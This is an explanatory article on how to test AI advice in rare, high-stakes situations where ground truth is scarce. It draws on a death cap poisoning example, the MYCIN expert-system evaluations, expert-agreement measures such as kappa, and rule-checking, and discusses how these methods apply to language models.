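# Evaluating AI advice for rare and extreme situations where ground truth is scarce

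## What makes advice on rare situations hard to mark

People now ask AI language models, like those behind ChatGPT, questions they would once have put to a doctor, an engineer or a neighbour. Some of these questions concern rare situations in which a wrong answer can do serious harm, such as a sudden illness after an unusual meal or a chemical smell from a nearby factory. The usual way to test the advice is to write questions and their correct answers, then count how often the model's answers match.

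That method needs *ground truth*, the fact that would settle whether advice was right. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* describes an 11-month study of a health care organisation that piloted five AI tools. The sellers had promised impressive results for all five, but several did extremely poorly. The researchers advise managers to examine the ground truth used to produce such figures.

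*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that a growing share of what people ask language models has no answer key, such as whether a ballot measure is worth its cost. In rare situations, there usually is a fact of the matter, such as whether the gas was explosive, but the tester may have no way to learn it.

### The mushroom case

In one invented case, someone picks wild mushrooms, cooks and eats them, starts vomiting ten hours later, and asks a model whether to go to hospital.

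The ten hours are alarming because they fit poisoning by amatoxins, which stop liver cells from making protein. The death cap, *Amanita phalloides*, and some related species contain these toxins. According to *Acute Liver Failure Caused by Amanita phalloides Poisoning*, symptoms begin 6 to 40 hours after the meal, on average after about ten, whereas toxic mushrooms that spare the liver usually cause vomiting within an hour or two. But Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues (2026) warn in *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* that an early onset does not always mean a harmless mushroom, and *Amanita phalloides Mushroom Poisonings* (Vo, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017) describes 14 patients, one of whom fell ill after only four hours.

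Then the patient may seem to get better. Vo and colleagues put this apparent recovery at 24 to 36 hours after the meal and liver failure at three to five days; *Medical error in treatment of Amanita phalloides poisoning in pre-hospital care* allows up to two days of improvement. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings*, by Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, reports on 39 suspected cases in northern California between November 2025 and March 2026. It divides the illness into three phases and leaves out the apparent recovery, but it adds that blood tests may show no liver injury during the first phase, so even a hospital can miss the poisoning. In the 2016 outbreak, an emergency department sent a woman home with a diagnosis of gastroenteritis, and she later needed a liver transplant. In the 2025–26 outbreak, a man of 29 went home with the same diagnosis, came back the next day and died four days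 later.

Often nobody finds out which mushroom a patient ate. *Trends in Mushroom Exposures Reported to the Florida Poison Information Center Network* (Chen, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,995 exposures, of which 76.7% involved an unknown type, as did all three deaths. Identification depends largely on who is available to do it. *Epidemiology and clinical aspect of mushroom poisonings in South Sardinia* (La Rosa, Corrias and colleagues, 2023) reports that the species was identified in 162 of 164 cases in southern Sardinia, where a public service of mushroom inspectors takes part.

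The California Department of Public Health advises people who have eaten a poisonous mushroom to seek help immediately, before any symptoms appear (*Outbreak of Severe Illness and Deaths*, 2026). So "go to hospital now" is sound advice for the person in the example, whatever the mushroom turns out to have been. A tester can know this and still never learn whether the person was in danger.

### Rare, extreme and unprecedented cases

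A *tail case* is a situation that is rare in a system's use, extreme in its stakes, or both. People often conflate rare cases, extreme cases and cases that have never happened, but the three need different tests.

Rare diseases are the clearest example of rarity. Each has some confirmed diagnoses, which a tester with time and access can collect. Models need this testing. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which openly available models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt listed the relevant signs.

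Extreme cases are not always rare. Drivers come across flooded roads every wet season, and one who asks whether to go on can drown if the answer is wrong. The tester has plenty of past events to learn from, but the acceptable error rate is lower than it would be for advice with less at stake.

Some situations have no precedent. In March 2011, a tsunami cut the power to several reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant at once. The people deciding whom to evacuate had no earlier accident of that kind to consult, and waiting would not have produced one. Evaluators can examine the reasoning behind advice for such a situation, but they have no past outcomes to check it against.

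The mushroom case is both rare and extreme, but how rare it is depends on what one counts. Badhe and colleagues mostly measure rarity by how often a fact appears in the text that models learn from. Death cap poisoning is rare in hospitals but probably well covered in print, so a model may handle it better than a more common complaint that few people have written about.

### Why ground truth is missing

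The simplest reason is that the event has seldom or never happened. California's poison control service normally learns of fewer than five amatoxin poisonings a year, which leaves few cases to test advice against. For some quantities there are no cases at all. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which uses language models to estimate risks, gives the example of the chance that someone finds a novel way to break into a computer system.

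A second difficulty, even when cases are plentiful, is that we see only the outcome of the action someone took. Suppose the person in the example goes to hospital, gets treatment and recovers. The treatment may have saved them, or they may have eaten something that only upset the stomach and would have recovered at home by the weekend. A randomised trial would separate these possibilities, but nobody would assign poisoned people to go without treatment. Vo and colleagues found no firm proof of benefit even for silibinin, an antidote derived from milk thistle, because such trials are so hard to run.

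The way officials count cases can make this worse. In the recent Californian outbreak, they counted only people who had signs of liver injury and were admitted to hospital within a week of the meal, so anyone who stayed at home and recovered was left out. Brandecker and colleagues also think that milder cases were under-reported. A tester can learn a good deal about hospital patients from their figures (32 recoveries, three transplants, four deaths), but almost nothing about what tends to happen to people who stay at home.

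Testers can turn to experts instead, but experts disagree, and testers may be tempted to drop the questions that divide them. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, removed every question for which their panel could not agree on a stable answer. This makes the marking fairer but also removes some of the cases where advice is hardest to give.

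Finally, sound advice can end badly by chance. Suppose a doctor advises a man of 55 with a heart condition to have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Even if the figure of 70 applies only to survivors, he can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it, so on these figures the advice is good. If 100 such men follow it, about eight will die from the operation, and a marker who judges by outcomes will fail the same advice about eight times and pass it about 92 times.

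People tend to rate the same decision higher when it turns out well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) showed 692 participants the bypass case from a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey, telling some that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the physician's decision at 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. A gap remained even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. A human grader who knows how a case ended is likely to show the same bias when marking a model's advice, which is a good reason to hide the outcome from graders.

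Bad advice can also look good by luck. In *Mushroom Poisoning*, a study of 51 patients at an emergency department in Bern, nobody died and 80% went home within a day. Telling all 51 to sleep it off would probably have looked fine in most cases, yet three of them had eaten death caps. This kind of luck averages out over thousands of cases, but not over three.

### What a piece of advice contains

Advice is harder to mark than an exam answer that is right or wrong as a whole, because its recommendation, urgency, reasons and *caveats* (the conditions or limits attached to it) can fail separately. Good advice for the mushroom eater would say to go to an emergency department now, explain that a ten-hour delay fits a poison that attacks the liver, and warn that feeling better doesn't prove they are safe.

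"See a doctor" is roughly the right recommendation but leaves out the urgency. "Stay home, and go in if it gets worse" is reasonable for a stomach bug, but here the caveat is the harmful part, because the patient may feel better while the liver is failing.

Researchers call advice that is less urgent than it should be *under-triage* and advice that is more urgent than it should be *over-triage*. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* notes that under-triage can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while over-triage mainly increases the use of health services. Someone has to decide how many unnecessary visits to accept for each emergency caught, and a model's answers contain such a trade-off even if nobody chose it. In the experiments of *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), capable models all ranked emergency patients well by urgency.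 The problems arose in turning the rankings into actions, so a test of ranking alone would have missed them.

A right-or-wrong mark also ignores how detailed an answer is. *SCORE* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating answers on subjects such as natural-hazard response, found that models trade off specific, precise information against broadly relevant but generic replies. A generic reply is hard to fault but may be of little use to someone whose home is about to flood.

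### From the case to the outcome

An AI gives advice on a case, the reader interprets the advice and acts on that interpretation, and an outcome follows. Each kind of test measures one of these steps.

| Link | What a test measures there | In the mushroom case |
|---|---|---|
| Case to advice | The model's answer to a short written case (a *vignette*), compared with an expert standard or with its answers to related questions | Does the model say to go to hospital now? |
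| Advice to understanding | What readers think the advice told them | Do readers grasp that feeling better proves nothing? |
| Understanding to action | What people do, or choose in a simulation | Does the person go tonight? |
| Action to outcome | Recovery, injury, death or damage in later records | Does the person recover? |

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the model's advice was right, but not whether patients would understand it or act on it, since only physicians read the answers. The share of people who do the right thing can be much smaller than the share who receive the right advice. In an invented example, if 95 of 100 people receive the right advice, 80% of those understand it, and 70% of those who understand it act on it, then about 53 of the 100 do the right thing.

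Vignettes also skip the step of gathering the relevant facts. In real use, a model has only what the user types, which may leave out something important. Brandecker and colleagues note that clinicians can miss amatoxin poisoning when nobody asks about mushrooms. A vignette that mentions both the mushrooms and the ten-hour delay therefore gives away much of the diagnosis.

### The basic measures

When ground truth is unavailable, testers mark advice against a *reference standard*, such as the judgement of an expert panel. Xiao and colleagues used a panel of two respiratory physicians, two emergency physicians and one other clinician with triage experience. Before any model answered, the panel decided which warning signs an answer to each question had to mention and what range of urgency was acceptable. Agreement with such a panel is evidence that advice is right, but not proof, because the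 panel can be wrong.

The *base rate* is how common a condition is in a population, before considering evidence from the particular case. It can be hard to establish. *Recent Advances in Toxic Wild Mushroom Distribution and Social Epidemiology* reports 2,876 registered mushroom poisonings in Slovakia from 2004 to 2020, including 698 suspected death cap cases and 141 confirmed by a laboratory. The base rate of death cap poisoning among registered cases is therefore 24% using the suspected count or 5% using the confirmed count. Adjusting either figure for the ten-hour delay requires Bayes' rule, the arithmetic for updating a probability on new evidence.

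*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a test or an adviser catches. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged as true ones. Dimitrova and colleagues describe a Chinese study of a statistical model (not a language model) for sorting mushroom-poisoning patients by urgency. The model's sensitivity was 93%, compared with 86% for physicians, and its false positive rate was 21%, compared with 34%. The two measures need to be read together, because a model that sends everyone to hospital has a sensitivity of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%. The model's lead in sensitivity is uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 81% to 99% for the model and from 72% to 95% for the physicians. Intervals this wide suggest that only about forty of the 245 test patients were true cases.

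If a *calibrated* model gives a 10% chance of liver damage in each of many cases, about one in ten of those patients should turn out to have it. Checking this takes many cases with known outcomes, which rare situations don't provide, so *Scalable Delphi* proposes checking calibration on similar tasks where the truth is observable. How far a good result carries over to the rare task is then a matter of judgement.

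### Why an average hides the tail

Most evaluations end in a single score, which mostly reflects common cases. Badhe and colleagues use the term *hidden stratification* for when a model scores very well overall but consistently fails a small, important group, such as patients with a rare and aggressive type of cancer. They add that popular benchmarks draw their questions largely from standard examinations and Wikipedia, so the score leaves out some rare cases entirely.

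Xiao and colleagues show the effect in 2026 models. They asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems and reported under-triage both overall and for the 50 questions that described emergencies.

| Model | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The averages look this bad only because a third of the questions were emergencies. The researchers chose that mix as a stress test and did not mean it to resemble real use. ChatGPT-5.5's 4.7% amounts to seven errors, four among the 50 emergencies and three among the other 100 questions. If emergencies made up one question in a hundred (an invented figure), the same performance would give an average of about 3%. Even if the model had under-triaged every emergency, the average would have risen only to about 4%.

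## How expert systems were validated

Researchers had to evaluate advice without known correct answers long before language models existed. From the 1970s they built *expert systems*, programs that give advice based on explicit written knowledge, usually if-then rules. These programs covered fields such as medicine and tax planning, where experts often disagreed.

### The MYCIN evaluations

MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics, first for patients with bacteria in the blood and later for patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. These patients often need treatment before a laboratory can identify the microbe, so the doctor has to work out which microbes are likely and choose drugs that work against them.

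*The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in a book on the MYCIN project, describes three studies of the program. In the first, which Shortliffe reported in his 1974 dissertation, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients. Their approval rate was just under 75%. For the second, the team recruited ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, and gave them the charts of 15 patients. The team had improved MYCIN's rules since the first study, but the approval rate was again about 75%.

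The team had wanted at least 90% before letting doctors use the program. But they couldn't tell whether 75% was a poor result, because they hadn't measured how often specialists would approve of each other's advice. The judges also knew they were marking a computer's advice. One objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", and that you would have to see the patient to judge. A human consultant working from the same chart would have had the same handicap.

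The third study dealt with both problems. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know MYCIN's rules on meningitis picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. One to three cases had to be viral, and there had to be at least one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous case. The researchers summarised each case up to the point of treatment and gave the summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. The human prescribers could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. Together with the treatment the patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case.

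Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the ten prescriptions. The researchers asked each judge to write down a preferred treatment first, then rate each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the judges did not know that one prescriber was a computer. In the table, "acceptable" includes both equivalent treatments and acceptable alternatives.

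| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
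| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

On its own, 65% would have looked like a failure. Next to the faculty average of 55.5%, it looks like expert performance. MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, though, so the result is better evidence that the program was as good as the specialists than that it was better. (*The Problem of Evaluation* puts the best faculty rating at 70–80%, which doesn't match the table.)

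The last column uses ground truth, since the laboratory eventually identified the microbes. Five of the seven misses came from one case of tuberculous meningitis, which was missed by the fellow, the resident, the student and two faculty members, including the one with the best human score. The overall ratings barely show that one case in ten produced most of the dangerous errors, which is the same problem averages have with other rare and extreme cases.

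The judges did not always favour a prescription that covered the microbe the laboratory later found. In three cases, MYCIN's prescription of penicillin alone covered the microbe but did not get majority support from the judges. In two of these cases most judges preferred a pair of drugs, and in the third they split four to four. Their objections were reasonable, because nobody knew the microbe when the decision was due. Judging prescriptions only by whether they covered the microbe would also reward doctors for prescribing more drugs than necessary. The hospital's own doctors never missed a treatable microbe, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

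*The Problem of Evaluation* defends the use of expert opinion with a hypothetical example. MYCIN recommends drugs against four likely bacteria, and the laboratory then finds a fifth, so rare that no expert expected it. The team's rule was that MYCIN was correct if it agreed with the experts, even if they all turned out to be wrong. This is a fair way to judge a decision made on limited information, but it can't detect errors that the experts share. An adviser might have passed such a test by agreeing with the Californian doctors who mistook mushroom poisoning for gastroenteritis and sent the patients home.

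The judges also disagreed a great deal. Reed Letsinger, then a graduate student on the project, reanalysed the ratings and found that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. The judges accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions put to them, or 53.5%, so two people accepting at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Letsinger found that a few odd cases, differences in strictness and rival schools of thought each explained little of the disagreement. He also found 37 inconsistent ratings, such as one judge giving different verdicts on identical treatments. Some judges seem to have reacted to the doses, which they were supposed to ignore.

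### Measuring a system by how well experts agree

When experts disagree widely, a tester can make their disagreement part of the test. *A protocol for testing expert-system reliability* (1994) does this for MENINGE, a program for diagnosing meningitis in children. The protocol compares the program, experts and physicians new to practice with one another, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct diagnoses.

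The comparisons need a measure of agreement that allows for chance. A common choice is *kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, work through an example in which an expert and a system sort 20 cases into three categories and agree on 65% of them. Given how often each uses each category, chance alone would produce 48.75% agreement, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.4875) / (1 − 0.4875), or about 0.32. With only 20 cases, this value is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The same formula gives a kappa of roughly 0.18 for the agreement between MYCIN's judges.

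The MENINGE protocol has two stages once everyone has answered the same cases:

1. Measure how well the experts agree with each other and how well the new physicians agree with each other. If expertise matters for these cases, the experts should agree more.
2. Measure how well the program agrees with the experts and how well it agrees with the new physicians. A program of expert standard should be closer to the experts.

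Suppose, hypothetically, that kappa is 0.60 among the experts and 0.35 among the new physicians. If the program's kappa is 0.57 with the experts and 0.40 with the new physicians, its answers look like those of another expert. If these figures are instead 0.42 and 0.41, the program agrees with the experts about as much as with the new physicians.

Testers include beginners to check whether the cases are hard enough. On easy cases everyone agrees, so a program's high agreement with experts would prove little. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a further comparison for when the experts agree well among themselves. The tester compares the program directly with their joint agreement, to see whether it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other.

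A program that recognised tuberculous meningitis when most experts missed it would lose marks under this protocol. Kappa, like an average score, can also stay high when a program fails on a few rare cases. A tester who cares about those cases would have to compute kappa for them separately, and would need enough of them for a reliable result.

### Checking the rules themselves

Expert systems also allowed testing without any cases, because anyone could read the rules. O'Keefe and O'Leary quote a distinction that O'Keefe, Balci and Smith drew in 1987 between *verification*, "building the system right", and *validation*, "building the right system". Verification means looking for faults in how the system is put together, while validation means judging whether its advice is good enough for its purpose.

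Most verification tools searched for unusual patterns in the rules:

- Contradictory rules apply to the same situation but give conflicting conclusions.
- Redundant rules apply to the same situation and give the same conclusion.
- Circular rules form a chain that leads back to its own starting point.
- Missing rules leave some situation without a conclusion.

A related fault is a rule that can never apply. In *Investigating the Validity of a Test Case Selection Methodology for Expert System Validation*, Michels, Abel and colleagues found one in a program that identifies birds. The rule required a certain colour to be "white", but the program accepted only "whitish" as an answer, so the rule never fired.

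The following four rules for people who have eaten wild mushrooms were invented for illustration only and are not sound medical advice.

| Rule | If the person | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | started vomiting six hours or more after the meal | Go to hospital now |
| 2 | started vomiting sooner than that and is still vomiting | Phone a poison centre |
| 3 | has stopped vomiting | Rest at home |
| 4 | has not vomited, but someone else who ate the meal has | Go to hospital now |

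Each rule looks plausible when read alone, so to find faults, a checker lists the situations the rules distinguish and notes which rules apply to each.

| Situation | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| Early vomiting, continuing | 2 |
| Early vomiting, stopped | 3 |
| Late vomiting, continuing | 1 |
| Late vomiting, stopped | 1 and 3 (contradiction) |
| No vomiting, someone else ill | 4 |
| No vomiting, nobody else ill | None (gap) |

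The contradiction affects people whose vomiting started late and then stopped, as happens during the apparent recovery from death cap poisoning. Under Rule 1 they should go to hospital, but under Rule 3 they should stay at home. The gap affects people who feel well and know of nobody else who is ill. No rule covers them, although California's health department would want them to seek help at once if they have eaten a poisonous mushroom.

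A tester can also count how many rules a set of cases exercises. If the invented patient who started vomiting after ten hours is still vomiting, that case exercises only Rule 1. Three cases are enough to exercise all four rules: late vomiting that has stopped, early vomiting that continues, and no vomiting when someone else is ill. These cases expose the contradiction but not the gap, because no rule covers the gap.

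Fixing the contradiction and the gap would not make the advice safe. Under Rule 3, someone who fell ill after four hours and then felt better would be advised to rest at home, but one of the death cap patients Vo and colleagues described fell ill after four hours. The rules might also leave out facts that matter. *Validating Underlying Knowledge* gives the example of investment rules that are logically complete and consistent but use only a client's risk tolerance and discretionary income, ignoring debts and age. Finding such omissions requires someone who knows the subject.

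Some systems attached numbers to their rules to show how strongly evidence supported a conclusion, and researchers could find some errors in those numbers without a patient or a panel. In one scheme, each rule has two numbers. The first is how often the evidence is present when the conclusion is true, divided by how often it is present when the conclusion is false. The second is the same ratio for when the evidence is absent. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of death cap patients and 10% of other patients have a long delay before vomiting. The first number is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the second is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. If the presence of a sign makes a conclusion more likely, its absence must make it less likely, so the two numbers can't both be above 1. O'Keefe and O'Leary report that when O'Leary checked a number of published systems for faults of this kind, almost all had applied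 the method wrongly or had unusual weights.

Automatic checking had a practical limit because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of rules. A tool called KB-Reducer took 40 seconds of computing time to check 30 rules and ten hours, about 900 times as long, to check 370.

### Cutting the inputs to a workable number

Testers checked an expert system's advice by running cases through it. Balci and Smith (1986), in *Validation of Expert System Performance*, complained that, with few exceptions, validation had been ad hoc, informal and sometimes "of dubious value". Researchers later described a more regular procedure, in which testers generate cases, run them through the system, compare its answers with those of experts and write a statement of how valid the system is. They then correct the faults and can repeat the process.

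The first step is difficult because even a small system can accept an enormous number of input combinations. The bird program that Michels and colleagues studied had 71 rules and could identify 65 birds from up to 14 inputs, which could combine in about 35 billion ways.

The solution is to group inputs that the rules treat alike. In the mushroom example, suppose a tester records the delay before vomiting in whole hours from 1 to 40, whether the vomiting has stopped, and whether anyone else is ill. There are 40 × 2 × 2 = 160 combinations for people who have vomited and two for people who haven't, for a total of 162. But the rules distinguish only between delays of less than six hours and longer ones, so they treat 7 hours and 20 hours alike. They also ignore whether anyone else is ill if the person has vomited. The 162 combinations therefore reduce to the six situations in the table above,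 and the tester can find out what the rules would do for all 162 by testing one case from each situation.

For the bird program, software did this automatically. It divided each input into ranges within which every value has the same effect, combined the ranges, and dropped any case that another case already covered. This reduced 35 billion cases to 1,380, of which 317 should lead to a particular conclusion and 1,063 should not. If that is still too many, testers can drop some, keeping more for the parts of the system where an error would lose the most money or lives.

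Michels and colleagues then checked whether sets reduced in this way could still reveal mistakes. They had no bird expert available, so they treated the corrected original program as always right. They made 36 versions of it, each with one deliberate error. From each faulty version they generated a new set of cases, ran it on both that version and the original, and looked for different answers. The cases that should lead to a particular conclusion revealed 26 of the errors. Adding cases that should not lead to it would have revealed seven more, and the researchers thought simple changes could deal with two of the remaining three.

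The method could not find the last error, a deleted rule. The software generated its test cases from the rules of the system under test, so it generated none for the missing rule. This is a serious weakness for rare situations, because a developer could easily forget to write a rule for a rare disease.

### The anonymous panel and the validity statement

Once there is a workable set of cases, someone has to judge the answers. Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, describe a panel method modelled on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by their answers. In the panel version, nobody has to guess who is who:

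1. The experts and the system all solve the same cases.
2. The organisers mix up the solutions and remove the names.
3. The experts rate all the solutions, including their own and the system's, and say how certain they are of each rating.
4. The organisers combine the ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each case.

The same experts solve the cases and judge the solutions, so the organisers can estimate how competent each expert is on a given case. They look at whether the expert answered "I don't know", whether the expert rated their own solution low after seeing the others, and how the other experts rated that solution. When the organisers combine the ratings, they give more weight to experts who seem competent on the case.

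This weighting is sensible for ordinary mistakes but can fail badly in a rare case. Suppose five experts consider the mushroom patient, and four diagnose a stomach bug while the fifth correctly suspects a death cap. The four give the fifth expert's solution low marks, which lowers her estimated competence, so her vote counts for less. If the system also suspected a death cap, it would get a low score even though it was right. Knauf and colleagues assume that the panel collectively knows everything, even if no single member does. In this example the panel did have the knowledge, but the scoring gave it little influence. Statistical models of judge error try to estimate competence more carefully.

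The last step is a *validity statement*, a description of how good the system is and for what. Knauf and colleagues propose different versions for different readers. A user might want an average score for the whole system or for each kind of conclusion, while a developer needs a score for each rule, based on the cases in which the system used it. To repair the system, the researchers look for "guilty" rules, whose conclusions the experts rated below another solution to the same cases. They then rewrite those rules to produce the solution the experts preferred.

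O'Keefe and O'Leary write that a system can be valid only for a particular range of inputs and a stated level of performance, which the testers should fix in advance. How strict the tests should be depends on which mistake is worse. They call the chance of rejecting a good system the *builder's risk* and the chance of accepting a bad one the *user's risk*. A company that used an expert system to configure computers could tolerate a high user's risk, because its staff had been doing the job poorly. For a medical system, the user's risk should be close to zero, though they admit this is very hard to show.

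Researchers also disagree about where the burden of proof lies. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe validation as a statistical test that assumes the system is valid until the evidence shows otherwise. They note that Hilden and Habbema objected, arguing that developers should have to prove a system is good. The objection is strongest for small tests. A system that gives dangerous advice in one case in ten has a 35% chance of giving none in ten randomly chosen cases (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so it would often pass such a test if it were presumed valid.

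MYCIN's evaluation supports only a fairly narrow claim of validity. On ten difficult cases of meningitis, eight outside specialists accepted its choice of drugs about as often as they accepted the choices of the best Stanford faculty. The evaluation did not test whether doctors would use the program or whether their patients would do better, and Yu and colleagues list both as open questions.

### What carries over to language models

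Blinding graders is as useful for language models as it was for MYCIN, but harder to do. MYCIN's answer was a short list of drugs, which the researchers could easily put in the same format as a doctor's prescription. A language model writes paragraphs, often in a recognisable style. Rewriting them in a standard format may remove the caveats and sense of urgency that graders should be assessing. Testers could instead leave the answers unchanged, ask the graders to guess which came from a model, and report how often they were right.

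Comparison with humans carries over to AI models more easily. If a panel approves 75% of a model's answers, the figure means little until the same panel has marked answers from people who had the same information. Which people to choose depends on what the tester wants to know. For advice on mushroom poisoning, toxicologists are the right comparison if the claim is that the model is as good as a specialist. But someone who falls ill at night after eating mushrooms might otherwise ask a friend or search the web, and a model could be much better than either even if it is worse than a toxicologist.

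Another useful test compares people's decisions with and without the system's help. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a test of EDP-XPERT, an expert system for auditors, in which auditors made an assessment, saw the program's output and could then revise their answer. Among relatively junior auditors, a significant number changed their minds. A similar test with a language model would show whether its advice changes people's decisions, which rating the advice alone can't show.

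Professional exams, which developers often use to advertise language models, have a poor standing in this literature. O'Keefe and O'Leary reject them as a measure of an expert system's expertise. One of their reasons, that exams test breadth while expert systems were narrow, matters less for language models, which are broad. Their other reason still applies. An exam normally sets the minimum standard for entering a profession, and passing it does not make someone an expert in the profession's hardest cases.

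Validation methods that depend on reading an expert system's rules do not work for language models. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, so testers cannot list it as rules and search them for contradictions. They also cannot count how many rules a set of test cases has exercised, or correct bad advice by replacing a single faulty rule.

Grouping inputs is also much less reliable with a language model. A tester can prove from the four mushroom rules that delays of 7 and 20 hours lead to the same advice, but can only guess that a language model's advice would be the same for both. The answer might change with the number of hours, the wording of the question or some irrelevant detail, and even the same question can get different answers. The six cases are still a good place to start, but testing them no longer establishes what advice the other 156 would get. Consistency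 checks, which compare a model's answers to related questions, can test whether inputs in the same group get the same advice.

Testers can still apply the old checks to written guidelines, which are often the standard they mark against. If a guideline contained the four mushroom rules, a model that told a patient with late vomiting to go to hospital after the vomiting stopped would follow Rule 1 and break Rule 3. Its mark would depend on which rule the grader consulted. Turning the guideline into explicit rules before the test would expose the conflict, and experts could then decide which rule should take precedence. They could also decide what to advise people with no symptoms, whom the guideline leaves out.

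A guideline is also a useful source of test cases, because a tester can make sure that each of its rules comes up at least once. But as with the bird program's test software, cases written only from the guideline will miss whatever the guideline omits, so some cases need to come from elsewhere, such as hospital records or calls to poison centres.

Adding knowledge to an expert system to correct one error can spoil its answers to cases it used to handle well. The MYCIN team therefore retested old cases, and *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping a library of them to rerun after every change. The same precaution makes sense for a language model, because its developer may update it without telling the tester exactly what has changed. The tester should keep some of the cases private, because a model may learn published ones during training.

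A validity statement for a language model should therefore name the version, the date, the kind of cases, and the people who judged the answers. An invented statement for the mushroom example might say that a blinded panel of toxicologists accepted the advice of the model's September version in 57 of 60 written cases, and the advice of emergency doctors in 54 of the same cases. It should add that two of the model's three failures involved patients who had started to feel better, and that every case mentioned the mushrooms, which a real patient might not think to mention.

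## Stating the claim and choosing the test cases

Before choosing cases, testers need to decide which claim the validity statement will address. "The model is safe in emergencies" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify who is asking, which emergencies count or what would make an answer unsafe, so a developer could read almost any result as support for it.

### Making a claim testable

A testable claim names the users, the situations, the errors that count and how bad each error is. For the mushroom example, a tester might replace "safe in emergencies" with the following claim, which uses invented thresholds.

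| Part of the claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Users | Adults without medical training who ask in their own words |
| Situations | They ate wild mushrooms in the past two days and have vomited since |
| Critical error | Advising them to stay at home, or treating the end of the vomiting as the end of the danger (under 1% of answers) |
| Serious error | Advising them to see a doctor, but not today (under 5%) |
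| Minor error | Sending adults to hospital who are vomiting but have eaten no mushrooms and have no other warning signs (under 20%) |

The last row is needed because a model that sends everyone to hospital would satisfy the others. The claim doesn't cover people who ate wild mushrooms but don't mention them. Those cases need a separate claim, for example that the model asks anyone who is vomiting what they have eaten.

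Small choices of definition can greatly change the result. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested a weather-safety assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using real alerts from the US National Weather Service. *False reassurance* meant telling users that there was no alert or no hazard while an official alert was active. *False alarm* meant reporting a threat in a place with no alert. One version of the assistant, which could see the alerts but had only a bare prompt, raised a false alarm in 28 of 32 places with no alert if any threat above "none" counted, but in only one if the threat had to be "moderate" or worse.

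Fadurudeen also changed a definition after seeing some results. At first, 6 of the finished assistant's 66 answers counted as false reassurance. Fadurudeen then wrote finer categories that separated denying a threat from playing it down, and the count fell to zero. The paper discloses the change, and the new categories may well be better, but it is hard to be sure because Fadurudeen had built the assistant and was the only person marking its answers. Testers can avoid this doubt by setting their definitions before they see any answers.

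The claim should also include a rule for counting replies that contain no advice. Fadurudeen asked the model, with no further instructions, how to prepare in a named place. In all 69 alert cases it replied by asking what the user was preparing for, so its false reassurance rate was 0%, the same as the finished assistant's.

### Where the cases come from

Records of past incidents supply the most realistic cases. To test rare-disease diagnosis, *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the records of 1,000 hospital patients for rare diseases. The model flagged 223 patients, and four medical students confirmed 192 instances of rare disease in 145 of them. The researchers then gave five openly available models a list of each patient's signs and symptoms. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the right disease first 20% of the time and left it out of its top ten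 60% of the time, the failure rate that Badhe and colleagues cite. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting result is that real records are untidy, with about 128 recorded findings for the average patient, which the researchers put at ten or more times the number in earlier public test sets.

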